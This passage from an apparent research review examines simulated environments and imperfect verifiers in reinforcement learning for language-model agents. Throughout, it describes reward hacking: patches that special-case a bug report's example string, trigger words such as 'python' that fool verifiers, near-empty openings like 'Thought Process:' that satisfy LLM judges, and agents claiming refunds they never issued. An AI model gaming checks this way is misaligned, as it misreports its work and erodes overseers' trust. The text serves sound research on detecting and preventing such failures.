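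The reference patch is a reasonable input during training because merged pull requests come with a fix even when the project no longer builds. Sun and colleagues used these fixes to assemble 16,550 tasks from 3,763 repositories without building any containers. The strongest argument for simulation is that it can use projects that no longer build, which real execution can't.

However, the reinforcement learning runs used only the three older collections, all of which have containers. Fine-tuning used a mixture of old and new tasks, and no experiment isolates what the new ones contributed. Each new task also lists fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. SWE-bench sorted its tests into these groups by running them before and after the fix, but Sun and colleagues do not explain how they sorted theirs without running anything. More seriously, nobody can measure how often the simulated verifier is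 wrong about a project that can't run.

In the headline result, the 32-billion-parameter agent resolved 68.2% of tasks when the simulated verifier chose among eight attempts at each. Two earlier verifiers, choosing among the same attempts, reached 59.4% and 59.6%. But the simulated verifier's input, as the method defines it, includes the reference patch and the hidden tests, and the paper describes no version without them for selection. The earlier verifiers judge from the trajectory, without that information. A developer with a new bug has neither a reference patch nor hidden tests, so 68.2% does not estimate how well this kind of selection would work in practice.

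The voting procedure is also puzzling. The researchers averaged three verifier verdicts per attempt to get a finer score, but they sampled them at temperature 0, which makes repeated answers nearly identical. Most scores would then be 0 or 1, leaving many ties among accepted attempts.

Even the 55.0% may depend on the reference patches. Sun and colleagues graded the final patches in containers, but they describe the transition model as supplying the replies during the attempts used for selection, and 55.0% is the score for a single such attempt. If the agent did work in the simulator during the test, the replies it received came from a model that had seen the solution, and they could have contained hints. For the fixed agent, however, the simulator's errors clearly outweighed any such help.

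Sun and colleagues do not report a container-based reinforcement learning run from the same starting model on the same tasks. They compare their agent with published ones instead, and say it significantly outperforms those trained with real execution, such as FrogBoss-32B at 54.6%. Its lead over FrogBoss-32B is two tasks, and the agents differ in much besides their training environment. In *SWE-Master* (2026), reinforcement learning in real environments raised an agent from 57.8% to 61.4%. That 3.6-point gain is close to SWE-World's 3.0, but the agent started from a higher score, where it may be harder to improve. The evidence supports using simulated environments to produce fine-tuning data. It also shows that they can help in reinforcement learning, but not how much performance an agent loses by training without containers.

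### DreamGym: a model in place of the whole environment

SWE-World keeps the files real, but DreamGym, the system presented in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), replaces the entire environment during training. It covers three benchmarks: WebShop, where agents find and buy products on a mock shopping site; ALFWorld, where they do household chores in text form; and a selection of 165 tasks from WebArena.

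A single fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters writes both what the agent sees next and the reward. It uses simplified text, such as a short list of products and buttons instead of a shopping page's HTML. Before writing the next state, it takes in the task, the attempt so far and some similar steps from a store of past attempts, and reasons about what the agent's action would do. It gives a reward of 1 at the final step if it judges the task complete, and 0 in all other cases.

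The same model also generates new tasks by modifying old ones. It starts from tasks whose rewards vary most across repeated attempts, which are the ones the agent solves about half the time. But when a model assigns the rewards, they may vary only because it scores similar attempts inconsistently, so the method could favour tasks that are hard to grade.

Chen and colleagues did train comparison agents in the real environments. These are the success rates with GRPO:

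| Benchmark and starting model | Real environment | DreamGym only | DreamGym, then a short real phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Llama 3B | 62.1% | 59.3% | 70.5% |
| WebShop, Llama 8B | 65.0% | 63.9% | 75.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen 7B | 66.1% | 68.3% | 72.1% |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3B | 65.3% | 62.1% | 65.0% |
| ALFWorld, Llama 8B | 70.9% | 66.3% | 75.9% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen 7B | 79.8% | 71.0% | 82.4% |
| WebArena, Llama 3B | 7.3% | 13.3% | 13.9% |
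| WebArena, Llama 8B | 6.1% | 9.1% | 9.7% |
| WebArena, Qwen 7B | 6.1% | 12.7% | 11.2% |

On WebShop, agents trained in DreamGym's simulation did about as well as agents trained in the real environment, but on ALFWorld they trailed by 3 to 9 points. They also trailed on ALFWorld with all three starting models under PPO, an older training algorithm. Chen and colleagues nonetheless describe DreamGym as on par with real training on both benchmarks.

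DreamGym's clearest lead is on WebArena, where the real environment worked badly. The researchers could run only four sessions at a time and had to restart the servers by hand. Some attempts failed to execute properly, and the benchmark's checker misjudged some tasks. The result is a good practical argument for simulation, since training with a model may work better than training on an unreliable website. It doesn't show that simulated replies are better than real ones from a website that works. The absolute scores are also low. The paper's text mentions success rates above 30% on WebArena, but its results table has none above 14.5%.

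The table in the DreamGym paper lists zero real data for DreamGym, compared with 80,000 real steps for the agents trained in the real environments. This counts only the agent's own training. The model that simulates the environment learned from 3,600 to 5,200 recorded trajectories per benchmark, many of them produced by people or strong agents. At about ten steps each, that is roughly 36,000 to 52,000 steps. Fewer may be enough, since a WebShop agent reached a success rate above 50% when trained with a simulator that had learned from 10,000 steps.

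The last column of the table is the most useful for a developer who can run some training in the real environment. After training in DreamGym, these agents took another 5,000 steps in the real environment. Across both algorithms, they beat agents trained only in the real environment in 15 of 18 comparisons. Real training may correct habits that suit only the simulator, though the experiment measured success rates and did not look for such habits.

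### A guarantee and its limits

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that training in a simulator improves an agent in the real environment if the simulator's errors are small enough:

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \;\ge\; G - T - 2\left(\frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_P\right)$$

The left side is the improvement in real expected reward when an update changes the policy from $\pi$ to $\pi'$. On the right, $G$ estimates the gain within the simulator, and $T$ is a penalty that grows with the size of the update. $\varepsilon_R$ is the largest error in the simulated reward over all states and actions. $\varepsilon_P$ is the largest error in the simulated next state, which is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 if the predicted and true outcomes never overlap. $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for a step. The discount factor $\gamma$,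 which is below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

In this formula, errors in the replies weigh more than errors in the reward, whereas the SWE-World experiments suggest that reward errors matter more. They differ because the formula describes the worst case, in which the agent never recovers from a wrong reply, so an error at step 3 spoils every later step.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a maximum reward of 1 and errors of 1% in both the reward and the reply, the reward term subtracts 0.2 and the reply term subtracts 3.6. If a task gives a reward of 1 on completion, the agent's expected reward can't rise by more than 1, so the formula doesn't guarantee any improvement. Chen and colleagues suggest that both errors can be very small in practice, but they don't measure either. Instead, they had GPT-4o rate 100 simulated trajectories for qualities such as consistency and hallucination. The case for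 DreamGym therefore depends on its benchmark results.

### Simia: one model as tool, user and judge

Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, use a general model, o4-mini, as the simulator without training it for that role. In Simia-RL, the reinforcement learning version of their method, o4-mini answers each of the agent's tool calls. When the attempt ends, o4-mini reads the transcript and assigns a reward of 1 or 0. For customer-service tasks, it also plays the customer.

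In one example, an agent requests the profile of a customer named `nina_cho_7712`. The prompt contains none, so the simulator makes up an email address, a street address and a date of birth. This need not harm training, since the details of a fictional customer are arbitrary. But the profile exists only in the transcript, and the simulator has to repeat it correctly from then on. There is also no database to check the final verdict against, so the model that decides whether the agent succeeded relies on a record it partly wrote.

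Li and colleagues compared simulated and real training on OfficeBench, a set of tasks involving documents, email and calendars. They trained a fine-tuned Qwen model on tasks that need one application and tested it on tasks that need two or three:

| Training | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Then reinforcement learning in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
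| Then reinforcement learning in the simulator | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The simulator did better, but the test sets seem to be small. Most of the paper's OfficeBench scores are whole multiples of 1/51 or 1/55, which suggests about 51 two-application tasks and 55 three-application tasks. If so, the simulator's lead was about two tasks in the first set and three in the second.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the simulator's more helpful error messages. When an agent tried to schedule a meeting at a bad time, the real environment returned a short, fixed failure message. The simulator's message explained that the meeting overlapped with a lunch break, and the agent corrected the time. If this explanation is right, the simulator helped because its messages were less realistic, and a developer might get the same benefit by writing better error messages for the real environment. The researchers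 do not say whether rewards in the real run came from o4-mini or OfficeBench's own checks, so some of the difference could come from how the rewards were assigned.

Li and colleagues' central claim is that a model can simulate an environment without access to its data. However, their OfficeBench prompt has a slot for the task's actual data, so the comparison with real training does not test that claim. The customer-service prompt has no such slot and relies on a reference conversation. Training with that prompt raised scores slightly on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, from 49.3% to 51.0% for one model and from 40.1% to 42.8% for another. Li and colleagues did not compare simulated with real training on those tasks, because the real version also needs a simulated customer.

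### Hallucination and state drift

Suppose a customer has a $100 travel voucher. The agent uses it to pay an $80 fare, and the simulator replies that the payment went through. Ten turns later, the agent charges a $50 baggage fee to the same voucher. A real database would reject the charge because only $20 is left. A simulator that works from the conversation may overlook the earlier payment and accept it. The agent has then practised overspending a voucher, and a judge that reads the transcript sees two successful payments.

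This is state drift, in which the simulator loses track of an earlier change because it keeps no separate record of the current state. In hallucination, the simulator invents a plausible but wrong result at a single step, such as accepting a $150 charge on the untouched voucher. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the main failures of simulated environments and tests how well models predict individual steps.

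Their benchmark has 400 tool calls from 167 environments that run as ordinary programs. For each call, a model receives the complete current state and the tool's source code. It has to predict the reply and every change to the stored data, and a program compares both predictions with what really happened. The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without extended reasoning:

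| Changes to the stored data | Number of calls | New state exactly right, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99–100% |
| 1 or 2 | 50 | 22–50% |
| 3 to 6 | 200 | 8.5–17.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 50 | 4–28% |

A model that always predicted "no change" would also get the perfect scores in the first row, so they are less impressive than they look. Some models did slightly better on the largest updates than on medium ones, because many large updates repeat one simple change across several records.

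A simulator can give the right reply even when it gets the state wrong. For four of the models, Liu and colleagues examined calls that should have changed at least three items but for which the model predicted the wrong state. In 50–64% of these cases, the reply still matched the real one exactly. In the voucher example, the simulator would correctly report the $80 payment but leave the balance at $100. The agent cannot notice this until a later step depends on the balance, and by then its behaviour may have adapted to the error.

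These figures probably overstate how often a simulator misleads an agent. A prediction counts as wrong if even one stored value differs, including timestamps that no model could predict, but an error in a value that nobody uses again does no harm. Li and colleagues also used a reasoning model, which might do better than models that answer directly.

The test is too easy in another respect, because each question supplies the true current state, so an error at one step never carries over to the next. A simulator that works from the conversation must also reconstruct the state. On calls that change a single item, the best model was right 72% of the time. If errors were independent and nothing corrected them, it would get five such calls in a row right 19% of the time.

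Liu and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model for this job. It predicted the new state correctly on 45.3% of all calls, compared with 42.3% for the best general model. Like the others, it was nearly always wrong on calls that change five or six items. Specialised training helped with simple updates, but did not make the model accurate enough to replace running the code.

### Letting a model write the rules instead of the replies

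A model can also write the environment once, as a program, and let a computer run it. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this for customer-service tasks. One agent turns a written company policy into database tables and rules that the database enforces. A second fills the tables with data close to the limits of those rules, such as a nearly empty voucher. A third explores this environment until it finds a task with a valid solution, and saves the final state of the database as the target. A trained agent succeeds if its database matches the target.

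The voucher's balance could not drift in such an environment, because the database stores it and rejects the second payment. The model that wrote the rules may still have misread the policy, but that error stays the same in every attempt, and a developer can find it in the code and correct it. A simulator's errors are harder to find because they may change with the wording of a request.

Zeng and colleagues generated 20,000 tasks in eight domains. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised their 32-billion-parameter agent's success rate on τ²-bench from 40.7% to 79.5%. Measuring how much of this gain came from real execution would require training a comparison agent on the same tasks with simulated replies.

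### Simulated users

When Li and colleagues tested agents on τ²-bench, they used GPT-4.1 to play the customer, since a database can't fill that role. They set its temperature to 0 so that the same conversation would draw nearly the same response each time. That makes scores easier to reproduce but limits the variety of customers an agent meets. In training, they prompt o4-mini to base the customer's next message on the flow of a reference conversation.

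If a judge assigns the reward from the transcript, an agent might learn to exploit a simulated customer by sounding convincing. For example, it could announce a refund that it never issued, and a customer who believed it would thank the agent and end the conversation. Zeng and colleagues criticise judge-based rewards for this reason, and their exact check of the database would catch the missing refund.

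That check would not catch an agent that had adapted to one predictable simulated customer. Suppose the customer always gives the order number in the first message. The agent never needs to ask for it, and its training reward can keep rising as it gets faster at handling this customer. The refunds are real, and the database ends up in the right state every time. But if a real customer leaves out the order number, the agent might guess it instead of asking. To detect this, developers can test the agent with customers it did not meet in training, played by a different model or by people, including some who forget details, change their minds or refuse the first offer.

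## Random errors and errors an agent can learn to trigger

An agent can adapt to a simulated customer who always behaves the same way, but not to one whose replies vary at random. Verifier errors can also be consistent or random. Suppose the container that tests the `kernS` patch runs out of memory on one attempt in ten, whatever the patch contains. The agent loses some rewards it deserved, but it can't change how often this happens. The tests every time accept the patch that special-cases the string from the bug report, so the agent can write such a patch again and be rewarded. An error rate counts both kinds of mistake alike, but they affect training very differently.

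### Random errors shrink the signal

Let *a* be the verifier's false positive rate and *b* its false negative rate. A right attempt earns a reward of 1 unless the verifier wrongly rejects it, so its expected reward is 1 − *b*. A wrong attempt earns a reward only if the verifier wrongly accepts it, so its expected reward is *a*. The gap between them is

$$J = (1-b) - a = 1 - a - b.$$

Statisticians call *J* Youden's index, and it equals 1 for a perfect verifier. If *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, right attempts earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so *J* = 0.7.

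When *J* is above zero, right attempts earn more reward on average than wrong ones, so training makes right attempts more likely. When *J* is zero, as with a verifier that judges at random, both earn the same on average and the updates have no consistent direction. When *J* is below zero, wrong attempts earn more on average, so training makes wrong attempts more likely.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out what this means for GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards. The expected advantage of a correct attempt exceeds that of an incorrect one by $J/\sigma$. If an agent solves a task 25% of the time, a perfect verifier gives a $\sigma$ of 0.433 and a difference of 2.31. The verifier in the example accepts 37.5% of attempts, which makes $\sigma$ 0.484 and the difference 1.45, so training starts with a signal about 63% as strong.

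Unlike precision, *J* does not depend on how often the agent succeeds, so training can work with a verifier that would be nearly useless for choosing a single attempt. On a task that the agent solves one time in a hundred, about 96% of the example verifier's rewards go to wrong attempts. But a right attempt is 4.5 times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one, and over many attempts the updates reflect that difference.

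All of this assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the attempt is right, not on its length, format, wording or anything else about it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call such errors random, and call errors systematic if they depend on the task and the content of the attempt.

### How much noise training tolerates

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a small Qwen model on 10,239 Python problems and flipping some of the test verdicts at random. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the held-out problems. These are the averages over five runs for each setting:

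| Wrong attempts accepted (*a*) | Right attempts rejected (*b*) | *J* | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed near *J* = 0, as predicted. Rad and colleagues also argue that noise affects only the speed of learning, not the final result, but their support for this claim is mainly mathematical. The noisy runs were still behind when training ended after 1,410 updates, so a developer with a fixed budget would get a worse agent.

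At the same *J*, false positives did more damage than false negatives. The formula suggests why. When an agent fails most of the time, a high false positive rate fills each group with undeserved passes, which increases $\sigma$. At a success rate of 12.8%, the difference in advantage is 1.56 if the verifier rejects 70% of right attempts, but only 0.68 if it accepts 70% of wrong ones. (The researchers' formula for late training favours false positives instead, but these runs probably ended too early for it to apply.)

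Real verifiers also differ in the kinds of errors they make. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes rule-based checkers that reject correct answers and LLM judges that accept incorrect ones. On a set of mathematics problems, according to the paper's figures as given by Gupta and Joshi, the rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones (*J* = 0.90). The LLM verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones (*J* = 0.50).

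Some models tolerate more noise than others. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which gives an average *J* of 0.2. A Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without noise. A Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although a *J* of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning.

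The effect of random noise also depends on the training setup. In a study by El Mansouri and colleagues, random noise lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points. The study used a fixed training length and a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from the starting model. The policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance. Noise weakens the effect of the reward, so the policy settles at a lower success rate, and longer training doesn't necessarily help.

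Contrary to the theory, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on purely random rewards, which have a *J* of zero, raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and one explanation is contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, this Qwen model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Evidence of noise tolerance from Qwen models on old mathematics benchmarks, including the 72.0% above, is therefore somewhat suspect.

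### A trick that always passes

Now suppose that the verifier's only mistake is that it always passes a trick that never does the task. An agent uses this trick in 1% of its attempts. It works honestly in the other 99% and succeeds in 25% of those. Each update multiplies the weight of a strategy by exp(0.1 × its average reward), an idealised rule of the kind that Rad and colleagues derive. For now, assume that the success rate of honest work stays constant.

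The trick earns 1 and honest work earns 0.25, so after *n* updates the ratio of tricks to honest attempts is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\,e^{0.1\,(1-0.25)\,n}.$$

The two are equal when *n* = ln(99) / 0.075, or after about 61 updates.

| Updates | Share of attempts using the trick | Average reward | Tasks really done | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 26% | 25% | 1.3% |
| 30 | 9% | 32% | 23% | 11% |
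| 61 | 49% | 62% | 13% | 57% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% | 1% | 96% |

The verifier stays the same in this example, but its false positive rate rises from 1.3% to 96% because the agent produces more of the wrong attempts that it accepts. *J* starts at 0.99 and stays above zero because the verifier accepts every correct attempt and rejects every wrong attempt that doesn't use the trick. A positive *J* therefore does not protect against a trick, because *J* averages over all wrong attempts while the agent can specialise in one kind.

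Even if the agent tried the trick in only one attempt in 10,000, the trick would overtake honest work after about 123 updates instead of 61. If honest work succeeded 80% of the time, the trick would need about 230 updates.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that honest work never improves. If training could instead reinforce correct honest attempts separately from incorrect ones, the correct ones would earn the same reward as the trick and grow just as fast. Since they start out nearly 25 times as common, they would end up as about 96% of all attempts and the trick as 4%. So the trick becomes dominant if it is easier to repeat than honest success. That is plausible for coding agents, because special-casing the example in a bug report works in much the same way on many bugs, while each real fix is different.

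Concern about this problem predates language-model agents. Everitt and colleagues showed in 2017 that a few states with corrupted rewards can make an agent perform almost as badly as possible. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied learned reward models of the kind used in training from human feedback. A policy overoptimises such a model when its score keeps rising after its true quality has stopped improving or begun to fall. According to Gupta and Joshi, the new element in training with tests and answer checkers is that developers often treat these proxies as exact.

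### Triggers planted in a correct verifier

Egashira and colleagues tested how different errors affect training by starting with a correct verifier and adding one type of mistake at a time. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so they always knew the true reward. They trained two base models for 500 updates, with four attempts at each of 64 problems per update, then tested them on 500 new sums:

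| Mistake added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
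| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors lowered Qwen's score by at most 3.4 points, but OLMo's fell by 13.5 when the verifier rejected half its right answers. Rejecting a common format barely lowered scores, because the models learned to avoid that format. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, which at first included nearly every right answer. Qwen learned to reply in Chinese and then improved at the sums.

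Training stalled when the verifier accepted answers within a fixed margin of the correct one. After about 50 updates, nearly every attempt passed, which left few groups with mixed results to learn from.

The two trigger words led to different results because the models wrote different kinds of answers around them. With "Certainly", the model began its reply with that word and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. With "python", it wrote Python code that it could not run and made up the output. For the sum above, it answered −033.054; the correct answer is 79.637.

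To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger *t*:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of attempts that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that attempt *y* would get from a correct verifier. A positive value means that attempts with the trigger tend to be better than average. The researchers trained a separate model for each of about 60 three-word phrases, always accepting any answer that contained the phrase. Four of them show the pattern:

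| Phrase | Attempts containing it before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Both common and rare phrases associated with correct work led to a plateau. Common phrases associated with bad work led to collapse. In the "reason step by" run, the model repeated its instructions over and over without answering. But rare phrases associated with bad work gradually disappeared, and those models did about as well as with a correct verifier.

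This last result qualifies the simple model, in which even a rare trick eventually dominates. A likely reason is that the rate of honest success rose quickly in these runs, from about 20% to almost 90%, so the trick soon had little advantage. The same reasoning fits another test, in which the verifier accepted "python" answers only half the time. The models then stopped exploiting the word, since honest work soon earned more reward.

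The verifier's initial error rate did not predict how well the trained models did. In one comparison, verifiers that accepted near misses in only one direction, either too high or too low, made fewer mistakes at the start than a verifier that accepted both. The models trained with them still did worse, especially OLMo, probably because the one-sided errors taught them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

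A policy also can't learn to exploit a mistake if it never produces the trigger. When the researchers started from a model trained to follow instructions, it never wrote "python" during training, so the mistake triggered by that word did no harm. The main patterns held across three repeated runs and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But the researchers used deliberately simple mistakes on a single kind of problem, and real verifiers may have several faults at once.

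### One phrase that satisfies a judge

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe an error that nobody planted. They discovered it when a training run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each response with a reference answer. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted only of openings such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step.", but the judge kept accepting them. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94.26% of the outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

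The researchers then gave several judges ten empty responses of this kind, including a blank space and a single colon, for questions from five datasets. They also measured how well each judge agreed with people on 500 ordinary responses:

| Judge | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst case | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
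| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but it was more than four times as likely to accept an empty response. Ordinary test sets contain few such responses, so a model can agree well with people on them and still have this weakness. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) likewise found that more accurate mathematics verifiers were not necessarily harder to hack. Gupta and Joshi recount that a policy in that study exploited a fine-tuned verifier that writes out its judgement, but not one that only outputs a classification.

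Zhao and colleagues made Master-RM-7B by adding 20,000 examples to a judge's training data, each containing only the first sentence of a model's solution and the label "NO". This nearly eliminated the problem without reducing agreement with people. Changing the judge's instructions worked less reliably. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five votes lowered the average error rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's error rate on school-level maths from 87.6% to zero, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a broader set of questions.

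Zhao and colleagues tested the repaired judge on fixed responses but did not use it as a reward in training. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Li, Wu and Liu that did use judges as rewards. With an ordinary judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. The runs differed only in their random seed, so chance partly decides whether a policy finds a trick that fools the judge. Training the judge on known tricks prevented the collapses, but a new search still found strings that fooled the repaired judges 9–31% of the time.

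### Leaky tests that did little harm

Weak tests also accept wrong answers consistently, but policies may not learn to exploit them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on the original tests in MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, with training on stricter ones. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on held-out problems differed by only 0.20. Over 800 updates, the share of false positives fell in one family of models and stayed level in two others.

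Almost half of the extra reward went to code with real bugs, so overly strict new tests don't fully explain the leak. The policies received this reward without learning to seek it, probably because the gaps in the tests had little in common, whereas the word "python" worked on every sum. For example, one exercise might lack a test for an empty list and another for negative numbers, so a bug that passes in the first would fail in the second.

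This is reassuring about scattered gaps in real test suites, such as the missing check for a numeric password in the Django task, but less so about special-casing, which could work on many tasks at once. The exercises are also much shorter than an agent's usual work, and the training may have been too short for a rarer trick to spread.

### Checking against a trusted verifier

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that a monitor cannot detect a spreading trick from the training record alone, even if it sees every response, verdict and gradient. When the verifier accepts two kinds of response and only one is right, the record would be identical if the other kind were right instead. Detecting the trick therefore requires another source of information about correctness, such as a person who reads the responses or a better verifier.

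Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasional use of a correct verifier is enough by training with the faulty verifier and switching to the correct one at regular intervals. For mistakes that had caused a plateau, using the correct verifier for one update in ten was mostly enough to restore learning, though learning remained slower. For the "python" trigger, one update in ten only slightly delayed the collapse, and preventing it took one in two.

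In most cases, the correct verifier's updates led the models to give correct answers that still included the trigger. The faulty verifier then accepted every attempt, so the models learned only from the correct verifier's updates. This explains why one update in ten from the correct verifier can be enough, and why learning is then slower. For "python", the faulty verifier's updates reinforced bad work, so the correct verifier's updates had to counteract them.

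A coding agent's developer could similarly use a reward model for most updates and run real tests for the rest. If testing one update in ten were enough, this would avoid 90% of the test runs. But tests can be wrong, whereas the verifier that Egashira and colleagues switched to was always right. Running the tests would expose a trick that works only on the reward model, but not the special-case `kernS` patch, which wrongly passes the tests too.

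### Why studies of noisy verifiers disagree

*An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) and *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) disagree about how much noise matters. Gupta and Joshi resolve most of the disagreement by distinguishing types of error. Plesner and colleagues flipped verdicts at random. When they flipped the verdicts on whole groups of attempts at a task, for up to 15% of groups, the best validation reward stayed within two points of the noise-free run. Flipping the verdicts on only 10% of individual attempts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

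Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model tended to give. Scores fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the answers and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them. These errors were consistent, but each applied to only one question, so the model could not learn a trick that worked across questions. The loss grew with the error rate, without a sudden collapse. A low error rate can cause collapse only if the policy can find a false positive that it can repeat across many tasks and that earns more reward than trying to solve them.

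Reducing the error rate is therefore not always the best way to improve a verifier. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) compares pairs of repairs that removed the same number of errors, and finds that true accuracy after training differed by up to 38 points between the two. The paper emphasises that all tasks train the same model parameters, so a trick learned on one task can spread to others, but good habits learned on other tasks can also displace it.

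### From short answers to agents

Most of this evidence comes from small models that write short answers. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and most tasks are mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies devoted to verifier errors in agent tasks.

A few agent experiments incidentally show the same pattern, including the hacked judge that Froger and colleagues reported in Gaia2 and the hacked simulated verifier in SWE-World. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) comes slightly closer to agent tasks because it includes checkers for the structured text that models write to call tools. Realistic bugs in these checkers let whole regions of wrong outputs pass, and simple search methods found those regions. But the optimisation was far simpler than training a language-model agent.

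The distinction between random and repeatable errors should carry over to agent tasks because it follows from how the updates work, but the numbers will probably differ. Success without a trick is often rarer on agent tasks and harder to improve, which leaves more time for a trick to become common. Long attempts also leave more room for tricks, and an agent with shell access may be able to change the files that decide its reward. But a trick that takes 30 correct steps is harder to find by chance than one that takes a single word, and agents usually train on fewer attempts because each one takes more compute.

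Error rates for agent verifiers are therefore hard to interpret. The 32-billion-parameter verifier in SWE-World has a *J* of about 0.50, and the WebVoyager judge that accepted 60% of failed web tasks has a *J* of 0.28. If their errors were random, both could still train an agent, but more slowly. Researchers could test whether the errors are random by training one agent with such a verifier and another with real verdicts flipped at random at the same rates, then comparing the two agents on trusted tests.

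## Whether exploitation can be predicted before training

Training one agent with a faulty verifier and another with random noise can show whether the verifier's errors are exploitable, but only after both runs are done. It would take less compute to predict, from the verifier and the starting policy, whether training will raise the true reward or only the proxy. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* argues that the training record can't settle this even during the run.

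Of three 2026 studies that forecast exploitation, one uses only tests of the verifier, one also uses samples from the starting policy, and one uses records of smaller training runs.

### Access-control rules with a computable true reward

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task for which a program can compute the true reward exactly. Access-control rules determine whether a request, such as an agent's attempt to send an email, is allowed or blocked. Each request has ten features, including the destination, the user's role and whether the message contains credentials. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to check them all. The model receives a request, the rules and the decision, and has to explain the decision in two to four sentences.

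A good explanation cites the features that caused the decision and no others. Suppose the rules block a request because a user who has not logged in is sending credentials to a public website. Those three features are a sufficient reason if the decision stays the same whatever values the other seven take. They are a minimal one if this stops being true when any of the three is left out. The program finds every minimal sufficient reason, then computes the explanation's precision *P* (the share of cited features that belong to such a reason) and recall *R* (the share of a reason's features that the explanation cites). The true reward combines them:

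$$r^* = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

It also subtracts penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. An explanation that cites the three relevant features and five irrelevant ones has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, so its true reward is 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues then built seven verifiers, each with a different flaw. Before any training, they tested these on prepared explanations of six kinds, from faithful ones to ones that cite every feature. They measured two properties. Selection error is the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half:

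$$s = P(\tilde r_x > \tilde r_y \mid r^*_x < r^*_y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\tilde r_x = \tilde r_y \mid r^*_x < r^*_y)$$

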